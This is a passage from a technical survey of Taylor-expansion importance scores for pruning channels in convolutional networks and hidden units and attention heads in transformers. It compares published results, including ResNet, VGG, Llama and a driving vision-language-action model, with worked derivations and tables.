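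Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the shuffling of images into batches. But the 2016 formula takes the absolute value for each image separately, so with a fixed network and the same images, the grouping should make no difference. Perhaps their code averaged over a batch before taking the absolute value, or another source of randomness, such as dropout (switching units off at random during training), was still active. A user can measure the noise by computing the ranking twice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) built *CNNPruner*, an interactive pruning tool that computes the ranking five times and shows how far each channel's rank moves. They expect ranks to move little for channels with high scores and a lot for those with low scores, which are the channels that pruning has to choose between.

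### What the 2016 procedure achieved

On the bird classifier, pruning by Taylor score gave the highest accuracy for nearly every number of deleted channels. Optimal Brain Damage was slightly worse for a given number of channels and clearly worse for a given amount of computation. Molchanov and colleagues also timed some of the pruned networks. The table lists operations in billions per input. Accuracy for ImageNet is top-5, the share of inputs for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The speed-ups are for an ordinary processor in the first four rows and for a laptop graphics chip in the last.

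| Network and task | Operations | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 102 flower species | 1.46 to 0.4 | 80.1% to 79.8% | 1.9 times |
| The same, pruned further | 1.46 to 0.2 | 80.1% to 74.1% | 2.6 times |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 31.0 to 11.5 | 89.3% to 87.0% | 1.7 times |
| The same, pruned further | 31.0 to 8.0 | 89.3% to 84.5% | 2.1 times |
| Video network, 25 hand gestures | 37.8 to 3.0 | 80.7% to 78.2% | 5.2 times |

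Pruning reduces the networks' running time proportionally less than their number of operations, because running time also depends on memory transfers and on how well the hardware parallelises the work. The flower classifier lost 0.3 points of accuracy while its operations fell by almost three quarters. VGG-16 on ImageNet lost more accuracy, probably because it needs more of its channels to distinguish a thousand varied classes.

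The accuracies depend on the training after deletion as well as on which channels are deleted. The VGG-16 network with 8 billion operations had 77.8 per cent accuracy when pruning stopped, and five more passes through the training data raised this to 84.5 per cent. On AlexNet with ImageNet, even random deletion gave an accuracy within a few points of that from the Taylor score at equal computation.

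### Why scores differ between layers

The correlation for raw scores was 0.73 within layers but only 0.14 across layers. The channels must therefore be in roughly the right order within each layer, while the layers themselves are in the wrong order. A simplified network shows where the scale of a layer's scores comes from.

Take a network with ReLUs and no biases. If one multiplies all the activations in a layer by a positive number $\alpha$, every weighted sum in the next layer grows by the same factor. A ReLU preserves the factor, and so does max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small patch. The logits $s_k$ therefore grow by the factor $\alpha$ too. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for such functions:

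$$\sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial h_i} = s_k,$$

where the sum runs over every activation in the layer. Multiplying by $\partial L/\partial s_k$ and adding over the classes gives

$$\sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_k s_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}.$$

The left side is the sum of the signed Taylor scores of all channels in the layer. The right side contains only the logits, so it is the same for every layer. For cross-entropy it equals $\sum_k p_k s_k - s_c$, which is the average of the logits weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the logit of the correct class.

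In this network too, the measured effect of removing a whole layer is the same for every layer. Setting all the activations in any layer to zero makes all the logits zero, so the network assigns the same probability to each of the 200 species and the loss is $\log 200 \approx 5.3$.

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a more general version for products of weight and gradient. The sum of these products is the same for any set of weights that completely separates the input from the output. If the network has biases, a layer's total is constant across layers only after adding the products of bias and gradient for the biases from that layer onwards. If biases are absent or small, the average score of a weight is therefore inversely proportional to the number of weights in its layer. Scores that drop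 the sign followed about the same pattern in measurements on an untrained VGG-19.

When every layer's scores add up to the same total, the largest layer has the lowest average score. If one scores the network once and then deletes a very large share of its weights, that layer can lose all its weights while other layers still have many, and no signal can then pass through the network. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse. They studied individual weights in untrained networks, but channel scores in a trained network also have equal totals across layers if the assumptions hold.

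A layer's width has a similar effect on its channels' scores. If a layer of 64 channels and a layer of 512 have the same total signed score, the average per channel is eight times as large in the narrow layer. This difference may be correct, since one channel out of 512 may well matter less than one out of 64.

However, the 2016 score also divides by the number of positions, because it averages over them instead of summing. In VGG-16, a channel has 50,176 positions in the first layer and 196 in the last. If both layers have the same total $T$, the average 2016 score before taking absolute values is $T/(50{,}176 \times 64)$ in the first layer and $T/(196 \times 512)$ in the last. The first layer's average is therefore 32 times smaller than the last layer's, whereas with summing it would be eight times larger.

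The oracle shows the opposite order, with the median channel less important in deeper layers. This mismatch probably explains much of the low correlation, although the totals need not be equal, because VGG-16 has biases and the actual score takes an absolute value for each image. Molchanov and colleagues report that raw Taylor scores rank the first layers "higher". They use rank 1 for the most important channel, so "higher" may mean that the first layers got larger rank numbers and looked less important, as the calculation predicts.

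The rescaling in step 3 removes any factor that all the channels in a layer share, including the number of positions. The exact formula matters little. Dividing by the root of the sum of squares gave a correlation of 0.73, dividing by the sum of the scores gave 0.71, and rescaling each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1 gave 0.67.

But rescaling also replaces real differences between layers with an assumption about width, because a typical rescaled score in a layer with $C$ channels is $1/\sqrt{C}$. This suits VGG-16, where the wide layers come late and the oracle also ranks late channels lower. It is less justified in a network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the next few layers and add it to their output. The input can then reach the network's output without passing through the bypassed layers, so the total for one of those layers can be much smaller than the total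 for the whole network. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that rescaling assumes equally important layers and fails in such networks.

### Gates and batch normalisation

The 2019 revision scores a channel by the squared batch average of its gate derivative, without layer-wise rescaling. Molchanov and colleagues delete the 100 lowest-scoring channels from an ImageNet classifier every 30 batches while continuing to train it. Between deletions, they smooth the scores by keeping 90 per cent of the old value, much as Mozer and Smolensky did.

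The networks they pruned use batch normalisation, so they also had to decide whether to put the gate before this step, on the filter's output, or after it. During training, batch normalisation takes all the activations $u_i$ of a channel, over every position and every image in the batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$.

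Each block in ResNet-18 has two convolutions, and a normalisation step directly follows the first. On CIFAR-10, the first convolution's scores had a correlation of 0.955 with the oracle when the gate was after this step, but 0.275 when it was before. The filters, data and number of training images were the same in both cases.

To see why, write the normalised activation as a function of a gate $g$ placed before the step:

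$$\hat{x}_i(g) = \frac{g\,(u_i - \mu)}{\sqrt{g^2\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, commonly 0.00001. Without $\varepsilon$, the gate cancels for every positive $g$. Halving the channel also halves its standard deviation, and the normalised values don't change. The loss on the batch is therefore completely flat in $g$, all the way down from 1, and its derivative is zero. At $g = 0$ the normalised values suddenly become zero and only the constant shift $\beta$ remains, so removal can do a lot of damage that the derivative cannot detect. With $\varepsilon$ included, the slope at $g = 1$ is

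$$\left.\frac{d\hat{x}_i}{dg}\right|_{g=1} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}\,\hat{x}_i.$$

For a channel with variance 1, this slope is a hundred-thousandth of the slope for a gate on the normalised values. The remaining score depends heavily on which channels have a small variance.

Higher-order terms do not solve the problem, because a function that is flat around $g = 1$ has zero derivatives of every order there. Molchanov and colleagues found that, with the gate before normalisation, the second-order Taylor score reached only 0.376 and Optimal Brain Damage 0.350, compared with 0.968 and 0.855 with the gate after it.

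When the gate is placed before normalisation, squaring the derivative for each image separately raises the correlation from 0.275 to 0.642. The images' contributions add up to almost zero over the batch, but each one can be large, and squaring them before adding keeps them from cancelling. The second convolution in the block had a correlation of 0.811 in both tests because its gate stayed in the same place. Its output joins the skip connection before the next normalisation step, so that step does not simply cancel the scaling of one channel.

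The same cancellation affects scores computed from a filter's weights. Tanaka and colleagues show that the products of weight and gradient sum to zero over all the weights entering a batch-normalised channel, at any point in training. Molchanov and colleagues had found that squaring the sum of these products gave a very low correlation for large groups of weights, which they attributed to gradients vanishing at convergence. Scale invariance is enough to explain the low correlation for filters that feed into batch normalisation, even in a network far from convergence. Squaring each weight's product before adding avoids the cancellation and gave a correlation of 0.892 over all layers of ResNet-18.

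With the gate after normalisation, the channel's value is $v_i = \gamma\hat{x}_i + \beta$, and the gate derivative becomes

$$\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma} + \beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}.$$

Training already computes both derivatives on the right, so scoring a channel takes two multiplications, an addition and a squaring. Leaving out the shift term and using the scale alone lowered the correlation over all layers of ResNet-101 from 0.965 to 0.866.

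The cancellation depends on using the statistics of the current batch. After training, a network normally uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ recorded earlier, so scaling the filter's output does change the normalised values. In this mode, a gate before normalisation has an ordinary nonzero derivative, but closing it sets the channel's final value to the constant $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$ instead of zero. The resulting score is usable, but its reference value is this constant.

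Across layers of ResNet-101, the 2019 score had a correlation of 0.965 with the oracle, compared with 0.587 for the weight norm and 0.287 for the 2016 score. The oracle used training images, but an oracle from test images gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.957).

A score can have a high correlation over all layers and still rank channels poorly within each layer, though. If some layers are much more important than others, a score that only orders the layers correctly will have a high overall correlation. On VGG-11 with batch normalisation, the 2016 score reached 0.968 over all layers but only 0.581 within layers, while the 2019 score reached 0.999 and 0.974.

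Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-101 from 7.80 to 4.70 billion operations and from 44.7 to 31.2 million parameters, while its error on ImageNet rose from 22.63 to 22.65 per cent. When they pruned it to 2.47 billion operations, the error was 24.62 per cent. ResNet-50, pruned to 2.25 billion operations, had an error of 25.50 per cent, about 2.4 points lower than two earlier pruning methods achieved with a similar number of operations. These are the lowest errors observed on the validation images during 25 passes of pruning and fine-tuning, so they are slightly optimistic.

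The choice of channels affected speed as well as accuracy. Pruning all kinds of layers in ResNet-101 removed 68 per cent of its operations and made it 1.51 times as fast on batches of 256 images. Pruning only the channels of the skip connections removed 33 per cent of the operations but made it 1.59 times as fast, with nearly the same error. The 2016 procedure's penalty for operations would not have favoured the second network.

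### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the Taylor score, mostly as a baseline or as one component of a larger method, and the results against simpler scores are mixed. *AgenticPruner* (2026), which uses a language model to choose pruning strategies, reports one of the clearer advantages for the Taylor score. After long fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 pruned with the Taylor score reached 77.04 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.12 and 75.89 per cent for two versions of the weight norm. The Taylor network kept slightly more computation, 1.77 billion multiply-and-add operations against 1.74 and 1.76 billion, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Scoring took 42 seconds instead of 8, a small difference compared with hours of fine-tuning.

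Sah, Chhabra and colleagues (2026), in *PruneNAS*, found almost no difference on average. Their method first calculates how much total importance each layer would lose at each possible width. A solver then picks the combination of widths that loses the least while meeting a limit on computation. They pruned ResNet-18 on the 102 flower species with several scores, averaging over three runs:

| Reduction in computation | Taylor score | Weight magnitude | LAMP |
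|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 89.51% | 89.21% | 89.97% |
| 3 times | 86.65% | 84.74% | 88.12% |
| 6 times | 83.50% | 83.69% | 85.28% |
| 9 times | 77.03% | 79.77% | 80.30% |

LAMP, a version of weight magnitude that adjusts for differences between layers, was best at every size. The Taylor score did better than plain magnitude at threefold reduction but worse at ninefold. Sah and colleagues limited pruning to 70 per cent of the channels in any group to prevent layer collapse. At ninefold reduction nearly every group reached this limit, so the scores had little effect on how many channels each layer kept.

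A separate comparison in *PruneNAS*, also at ninefold reduction, reversed the order, with 82.79 per cent accuracy for the Taylor score and 82.35 for the weight norm. The Taylor figure matches the paper's result for pruning in several rounds with training in between, so the schedule may explain the reversal. The schedule also mattered far more than the choice of score, as accuracy was only 74.66 per cent when *PruneNAS* did all the pruning in one step.

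The ResNet-50 result published in 2019 no longer looks strong either. Sah and colleagues list it with 74.50 per cent accuracy at 2.25 billion operations, while group Fisher pruning (GFP), a later method, has 76.42 per cent at 2.04 billion. GFP started from a slightly more accurate network, and the training schedules differ, but it also lost less accuracy, 0.37 points compared with 1.68. GFP also uses gradients to score channels, so the comparison isn't evidence against gradient-based scores in general.

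*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) distinguishes how relevant a channel is to the task from how easily it can be replaced locally. Across 11 additional combinations of data set and network, the best score for local replaceability modestly outperformed the Taylor score, with an area under the curve 0.044 higher on average. It was better on nine of them. The Taylor score was better by 0.055 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the two scores were practically level for AlexNet on a subset of ImageNet.

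The chosen local score beat the Taylor score in 43 of 53 runs, even when it was selected using only other training runs of the same network. Selecting it this way avoids the bias towards local scores that would come from picking the best one after seeing the results. The Taylor score came closer to the local scores than the other methods tested did, which *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* attributes to its being partly sensitive to local replaceability.

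*FAIR-Pruner* (Lin, Hussien and colleagues, 2025) uses the Taylor score only to protect sensitive channels from deletion. Lin and colleagues consider comparisons of scores across layers fragile, and they observe that within a layer a few very sensitive channels score high while the rest have nearly equal low scores. They therefore rank channels for deletion by another measure, which is low if a channel responds in much the same way to every class.

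For each layer, the method takes the $m$ best candidates for deletion and the $m$ channels with the highest Taylor scores, and calculates the share of candidates that are also in the second group. It then chooses the largest $m$ that keeps this share within a set tolerance. It never compares scores between layers. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, it can delete at most 52 channels from a layer of 100, because any two larger groups would overlap by more than 10 per cent. This limit prevents layer collapse.

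Lin and colleagues also tested, on VGG-16 with batch normalisation, whether a second-order score would protect channels better. At a tolerance of 10 per cent, both versions deleted about 23 per cent of the parameters. Without retraining, accuracy fell by 76 points with the first-order score and by 43 with the second-order one. After three passes of fine-tuning, the first-order version reached 87.60 per cent and the second-order version 87.64. When the method deleted more than half of the parameters, the second-order version finished 1.75 points ahead, but the first-order version had been slightly ahead one pass earlier, so this gap may be noise.

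*InterPruner* (2026), a method for object detectors that combine several kinds of input, distinguishes the loss change immediately after deleting a channel from the change that remains after full retraining. The Taylor score and the oracle both concern the immediate change, but an engineer who retrains the network cares about the one that remains. Measuring that change would mean retraining the network once for every channel, so *InterPruner* extends the Taylor expansion to estimate how much of the loss retraining would recover. In the *AgenticPruner* comparison, accuracy straight after pruning was between 0.08 and 0.14 per cent for all three scores, and the best and worst differed by almost two points only after retraining.

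## Scoring hidden units in transformers

The Taylor score works for a transformer's hidden units much as it does for channels, with the tokens of a text replacing the positions in a grid. But each hidden unit has weights in three matrices, so one can score either its activation or its weights, and the resulting rankings can differ.

### Where the gate goes

Most current language models use a gated feed-forward block. The block multiplies each token's input vector $x$ by two matrices, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to one of the results, and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate. A third matrix, the down-projection, turns the product $h$ into the output $y$:

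$$h_j = \phi(z_j)\,u_j, \qquad z = xW_{\text{gate}}, \qquad u = xW_{\text{up}}, \qquad y = \sum_j h_j\,W_{\text{down}}^{(j)},$$

where $W_{\text{down}}^{(j)}$ is row $j$ of the down-projection. The matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ is a learned part of the block, unrelated to the fixed multiplier $g$ in the derivation of the score.

*GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani et al., 2025) writes the output as a sum over hidden units in this way. The gate $g$ belongs on $h_j$, just before the down-projection, because setting $h_j$ to zero removes exactly one term of the sum. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$, column $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ and row $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ then no longer affect the output, so an engineer can delete all three. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 11,008 hidden units each, this removes 12,288 weights per unit. The smaller matrices run faster on ordinary hardware.

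*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son et al., 2026) places the gate at this point and sums activation times gradient over the tokens. It then averages the absolute value of each example's sum over the examples, as in the 2016 rule for channels. The problem with batch normalisation does not arise here because the down-projection mixes all the hidden units before the next normalisation step, which therefore cannot cancel the scaling of a single unit.

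An attention head's gate multiplies the head's output just before the attention layer's output projection. Several heads often share their key and value projections, so Kim and colleagues remove a head by deleting only its query weights and its part of the output projection.

### Scoring the activation or the weights

Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, brought gradient-based structural pruning to large language models by scoring weights. Their method first finds groups of weights that must be deleted together, such as the three sets belonging to a hidden unit. As Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Before Parc Fermé*, write it, the score of a group $G$ is

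$$S(G) = \sum_{w \in G} \left| w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|.$$

A small calculation shows how this differs from the Taylor score. Suppose a hidden unit has up weights $(3, -1)$, gate weights $(1, 1)$ and down weights $(0.5, -0.25)$, $\phi$ is a ReLU, and one token's input is $(1, 1)$. Then $u = 2$, $z = 2$ and $h = 4$. If the loss has a slope of −0.1 with respect to each of the block's two outputs, its slope with respect to $h$ is −0.025, so the Taylor score is −0.1.

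| Matrix | Weight times gradient | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −0.15 and 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gate | −0.05 and −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Down | −0.2 and 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three | | −0.3 | 0.6 |

In each matrix, the signed sum equals the Taylor score, as it does for the weights of a convolutional filter. Adding the sums from all three matrices counts the same removal three times, since zeroing the unit's weights in any one matrix would switch it off. This factor of three is shared by all hidden units, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it can matter when ranking hidden units together with attention heads.

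With absolute values, the total is six times the Taylor score, and the factor varies from unit to unit. A unit whose effects on different outputs cancel can have a Taylor score of zero and a large grouped score. The large score may still be a sensible warning, because the effects cancel only in the linear estimate.

So the two approaches rank units identically if $\phi$ is a ReLU and one keeps the signs within each group and averages over tokens and examples in the same way. Most language models replace the ReLU with the smoother SiLU function, $\phi(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The up weights and the down weights still give the exact Taylor score. The gate weights give the Taylor score at each token multiplied by $1 + z(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 1.24 at $z = 2$ and −0.76 at $z = -2$. Someone who already has the weight gradients can therefore get the exact score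 from the down weights alone.

Published formulas do not always distinguish between these versions. *MuCRASP* (Dutta and Aditya, 2026) presents a pruning method for models that reason about images and text. Its general formula adds the signed products over a unit's weights and then takes the absolute value. Its formula for feed-forward units takes the absolute value for each weight. In the example above, these formulas give 0.3 and 0.6, respectively.

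Activation and weight scores that include the gradient both stay the same when a unit is rescaled. Multiplying a unit's up weights by 10 and dividing its down weights by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged. The activation becomes ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller, so the Taylor score stays the same, as does each product of weight and gradient. A score that uses only one of the two factors does change. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tested such rescalings, by factors from 0.125 to 10, in three layers of the small language model TinyLlama. The model's predictions never changed, but the sets of 128 units with the highest gradient scores before and after rescaling overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.42. Average activation has the same weakness. However, training does not set these scales at random, so rankings in practice are probably less arbitrary than this test suggests.

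### Memory, calibration data and cheaper substitutes

The usual objection to gradient scores in large models is that they need too much memory. In *TriSP*, Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026) point out that LLM-Pruner has to store a gradient for every pretrained weight. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take about 13 GB in 16-bit numbers, and their gradients take about another 13 GB.

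This objection applies mainly to weight scores. With a gate on each hidden unit, the weights can stay frozen and only one running total per unit has to be kept during the backward pass, or 352,256 numbers for Llama-2-7B. The backward pass still requires activations from the forward pass. The values of $h$ alone take 0.7 MB per token in 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, and other intermediate results must be stored too. Shorter texts reduce this memory use, but not the memory needed for weight gradients.

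Low-rank adapters can also save memory. An adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer parameters to train. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, compute gradients only for the thin matrices and use them to approximate the gradient of each frozen weight. They used each of three scores to remove half the parameters of two language models, then measured average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks. The memory and time figures are for scoring and pruning LLaMA-7B.

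| Score | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 66.09% | 71.60% | | |
| Weight magnitude | 52.79% | 56.49% | 5.5 GB | 982 s |
| Full gradients | 56.28% | 64.05% | 11.6 GB | 1,949 s |
| Adapter gradients | 56.57% | 64.19% | 5.5 GB | 984 s |

The memory figures are useful only for comparing the scores, since all are below the 12.9 GB that Liu and colleagues list for the unpruned LLaMA-7B. Both gradient scores clearly beat magnitude, especially on Mistral. The adapter score did as well as the full-gradient score even though it ranks weights differently. With adapters of rank 64, the setting used for these models, the rank correlation between the two scores was a little over 0.75 overall and over 0.85 in attention layers. It must therefore have been lower in feed-forward layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gradients of feed-forward layers vary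 in more directions than a thin matrix can represent.

Activation-only scores need no backward pass. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes the compression of a Polish language model, averages the absolute activation of each hidden unit over a set of samples and squares the average. As printed, its formula then sums these squares over all layers for units with the same index. Hidden unit 17 in one layer has no particular connection with hidden unit 17 in the next, though the sum would make sense for the coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer.

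Wanda, a widely used pruning score, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) adapts it to hidden units by multiplying a unit's root-mean-square activation by the length of its row in the down-projection. This product measures how much the unit adds to the block's output, but not whether that addition affects the loss. Like the Taylor score, it stays the same when the activation is scaled up and the row is scaled down by the same factor.

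Scores based only on weights need no data but can fail badly in gated blocks. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) tested four such scores on Llama-3.2 models. Pruning with three of them, including the Euclidean norm, immediately caused catastrophic degradation. Only the range of a unit's incoming weights (largest minus smallest) was usable.

Every score that uses data depends on a calibration set, which is usually small. Kim and colleagues used 100 driving clips, *Scalpel and Brush* used 150 problems, and Kara laouar and colleagues used 512 samples of Wikipedia text. Experiments with GLASS show that the choice of text can matter more than the choice between an activation score and a Taylor score.

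### Taylor scores against activation and magnitude scores

GLASS skips half of the hidden units in each layer while a model writes its answer. An earlier method, GRIFFIN, keeps the units with the largest activations on the user's prompt, which becomes unreliable when the prompt is short and the answer is long. Sattarifard and colleagues therefore average each unit's rank on the prompt with its rank on a general score computed once in advance. One version uses the average size of the unit's activation as the general score, and the other takes the absolute value of the unit's Taylor score at every token and averages those values.

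They tested ten models on 3,602 instructions that call for long answers. The table lists perplexity on text written by the full model. Lower values mean the reduced model predicts this text better.

| Model | GRIFFIN | With activation score | With Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 14B | 3.90 | 4.14 | 3.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.43 | 5.58 | 5.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.77 | 2.49 | 2.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.25 | 4.04 | 4.03 |
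| Mistral 7B | 5.01 | 4.48 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 23.16 | 12.72 | 14.42 |

The Taylor version had lower perplexity on seven of the ten models and lower KL divergence on eight. KL divergence measures how far the reduced model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. On three models the perplexities differed by less than half a per cent. Both versions take half of their ranking from activations on the prompt, which limits how much they can differ. On short tasks, the Taylor version performed about the same as GRIFFIN, so the general score hardly helped there.

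For calibration, Sattarifard and colleagues let each model generate its own text from an empty prompt. On Gemma 7B, replacing the activation score with the Taylor score reduced the KL divergence from 0.600 to 0.566. When they calibrated the Taylor score on Wikipedia text instead, the divergence was 0.683, worse than the 0.600 for the activation score on the model's own text. The pattern was the same for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen 2.5 7B, however, tends to write Chinese from an empty prompt, and Sattarifard and colleagues suspect this is why both versions had higher perplexity than GRIFFIN on the English test.

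TriSP combines an activation score with a gradient term. Its activation score is a unit's average down weight in absolute size, multiplied by the norm of its activation. The gradient term multiplies each weight by its average absolute gradient, averages over the unit's down weights, and then also multiplies by the activation norm. Kara laouar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the two, and tested the parts separately on Vicuna-7B, without retraining:

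| Share pruned | Activation score | Gradient term | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.92 | 8.91 | 8.81 |
| 30% | 11.26 | 12.17 | 10.95 |
| 40% | 16.12 | 17.14 | 15.83 |

These are perplexities on Wikipedia text. The activation score did better than the gradient term at 30 and 40 per cent, but this is not a clean test of the Taylor score. The gradient of a down weight already contains the activation as a factor, so the gradient term counts the activation twice. It is also no longer immune to rescaling.

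They also compared LLM-Pruner with FLAP, which scores units by the variance of their activations and the size of their weights. On six reasoning benchmarks, the unpruned Llama-2-7B averaged 63.79 per cent. After pruning by 20 per cent without any repair, LLM-Pruner averaged 56.35 per cent and FLAP 54.51, but at 50 per cent LLM-Pruner averaged 34.11 and FLAP 40.84. The scores may not be the main reason for this reversal, because FLAP also adjusts how much it removes from each layer. TriSP does the same, and when it pruned by 50 per cent, removing an equal share from every layer instead raised perplexity from 27.63 to 53.46.

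Some theory favours gradients. In *Train Large, Deploy Compact*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse a toy attention model and compare pruning that preserves a layer's output with pruning that uses the gradient of the final loss. In both cases the error in the loss grows in proportion to the disturbance that pruning causes, but for the output-preserving method it also depends on the size of the weights elsewhere in the attention module. They call the setting stylised, and real models have many layers through which errors can grow or shrink.

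### One model, two losses

Kim and colleagues pruned Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a vision-language-action model (VLA) for driving. Its language model takes camera images and generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A second network, the action expert, uses the language model's internal state to produce a trajectory in ten steps, starting from random noise.

The language model affects two losses, the cross-entropy of the written explanation and the error of the action expert's predictions (the trajectory loss). Kim and colleagues computed each unit's Taylor score under both, backpropagating the trajectory loss through the action expert into the language model. The two rankings of units within each layer largely agreed through layer 21 of 36 but diverged in later layers. They still diverged when only the explanation's tokens were counted. At these tokens, units help predict the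 next word and supply information for steering, and different units matter for each.

Their method ranks each unit's importance for each of the two losses and uses the higher rank, so it removes a unit early only if the unit is unimportant for both. They removed about 40 per cent of the heads and hidden units in every layer of the language model, or 24 per cent of all parameters, without retraining. The table lists the average distance between the recorded path and the best of six predicted paths, and accuracy on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes.

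| Method | Path error | LingoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 0.842 m | 73.2% |
| Wanda, adapted to whole units | 2.975 m | 9.2% |
| LLM-Pruner | 1.451 m | 44.8% |
| Taylor score, explanation loss | 1.584 m | 30.2% |
| Taylor score, trajectory loss | 1.008 m | 37.0% |
| Taylor score, higher of two ranks | 0.950 m | 68.8% |

Answering "yes" to every LingoQA question scores 37.6 per cent, so neither single-loss ranking preserved a useful ability to answer questions. The model pruned using the explanation loss had the second-lowest explanation loss of the pruned models, yet it failed on other questions about the same kinds of scene, so judging pruning by the loss that guided it can be misleading. Combining the losses raised accuracy by more than 30 points with the same Taylor formula, clips and number of deletions.

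Tests in a driving simulator are harder to interpret. On the main set of scenes, the unpruned model scored 0.750, the model pruned with LLM-Pruner scored 0.811, and the model pruned with the combined ranking scored 0.828. Pruning is unlikely to have improved the model's driving in general, so small differences on this test are weak evidence of a ranking's quality.

In the action expert, a tenth of the hidden units accounted for about 98 per cent of the total Taylor score. When Kim and colleagues used this score to choose which 516 of the 8,256 hidden units to keep in each layer, the path error went from 0.950 to 0.951 metres. Keeping the same number at random gave an error of 3.466 metres. Choosing by weight magnitude worked about as well as the Taylor score on ordinary clips, but significantly worse on unusual ones at the two highest pruning levels.

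### Answer tokens and reasoning tokens

With language models that reason before answering, one must similarly choose which tokens to measure the loss on. Mishra studied this choice in four models that solve school mathematics problems. Two are versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The other two are ordinary instruction-following models of the same sizes.

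Mishra measured the importance of attention heads by removal rather than by gradient. A head's importance is the rise in loss when its average output replaces its actual output. Mishra computed this on 128 correctly solved problems, once for the final-answer tokens and once for the reasoning tokens.

The loss on the final answer tokens contains almost no information about which heads matter for the reasoning. The model has usually stated the answer by the end of its reasoning and only has to copy it, which it can still do with most heads removed. The loss on these tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, and it rose by 1.24 to 1.65 when Mishra deleted the reasoning from the input. In the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a single head accounted for about 97 per cent of the total importance in one and nearly 100 per cent in the other, so the order of the remaining heads was nearly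 arbitrary.

Mishra then removed the lowest-ranked heads. For each model, Mishra chose the number of heads whose removal cut accuracy to about half when the ranking was based on reasoning tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy lost by scoring answer tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 40 of 336 | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| 1.5B, instruction-following | 44 of 336 | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 |
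| 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 118 of 784 | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| 7B, instruction-following | 118 of 784 | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The loss of accuracy appeared in all five repetitions with new calibration problems on the small models. Mishra ran only three repetitions on the 7B models, and the results vary too much to be conclusive. Scoring the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted did no better on the small models, so avoiding the copying is not enough; the score has to include the reasoning. Ranking by weight magnitude did even worse, leaving the first model with about 1 per cent accuracy.

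A gradient score would have the same problem, because it contains the factor $1-p$. At a loss of 0.00009, this factor makes every unit's score on that token about ten thousand times smaller. One of the two losses in *Scalpel and Brush* has this problem because it places the reference answer after the model's own reasoning. This loss is tiny if the reasoning reached that answer, but can be large if it reached another.

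Perplexity did not reliably reveal the damage. In both 7B models, scoring the answer tokens gave a slightly lower loss on the reasoning text after pruning, even though one model's accuracy was 20.5 points lower.

Before running the test, Mishra also predicted that accuracy would fall more in models whose importance was concentrated in one head. The rank correlation across the four models was −0.80, the opposite of the prediction, but Mishra calls the question unresolved because there are only four points and two of the values are very noisy. The explanation that concentration is confounded with model size does not fit the reported figures, because the two most concentrated models, those trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, include one of each size.

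### Units too small to measure

Heads are large enough to measure one at a time, but hidden units may not be. In the 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, Mishra found a median effect of 0.000024 for a single hidden unit. A change as small as a rounding error moved the loss by 0.0001, about four times as much. Mishra then compared the rankings from two halves of the calibration problems. The rank correlation was 0.06 for single units, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100, and stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. It was −0.37 for groups of three, so the individual values are rough, but the rise between 30 and 100 is clear.

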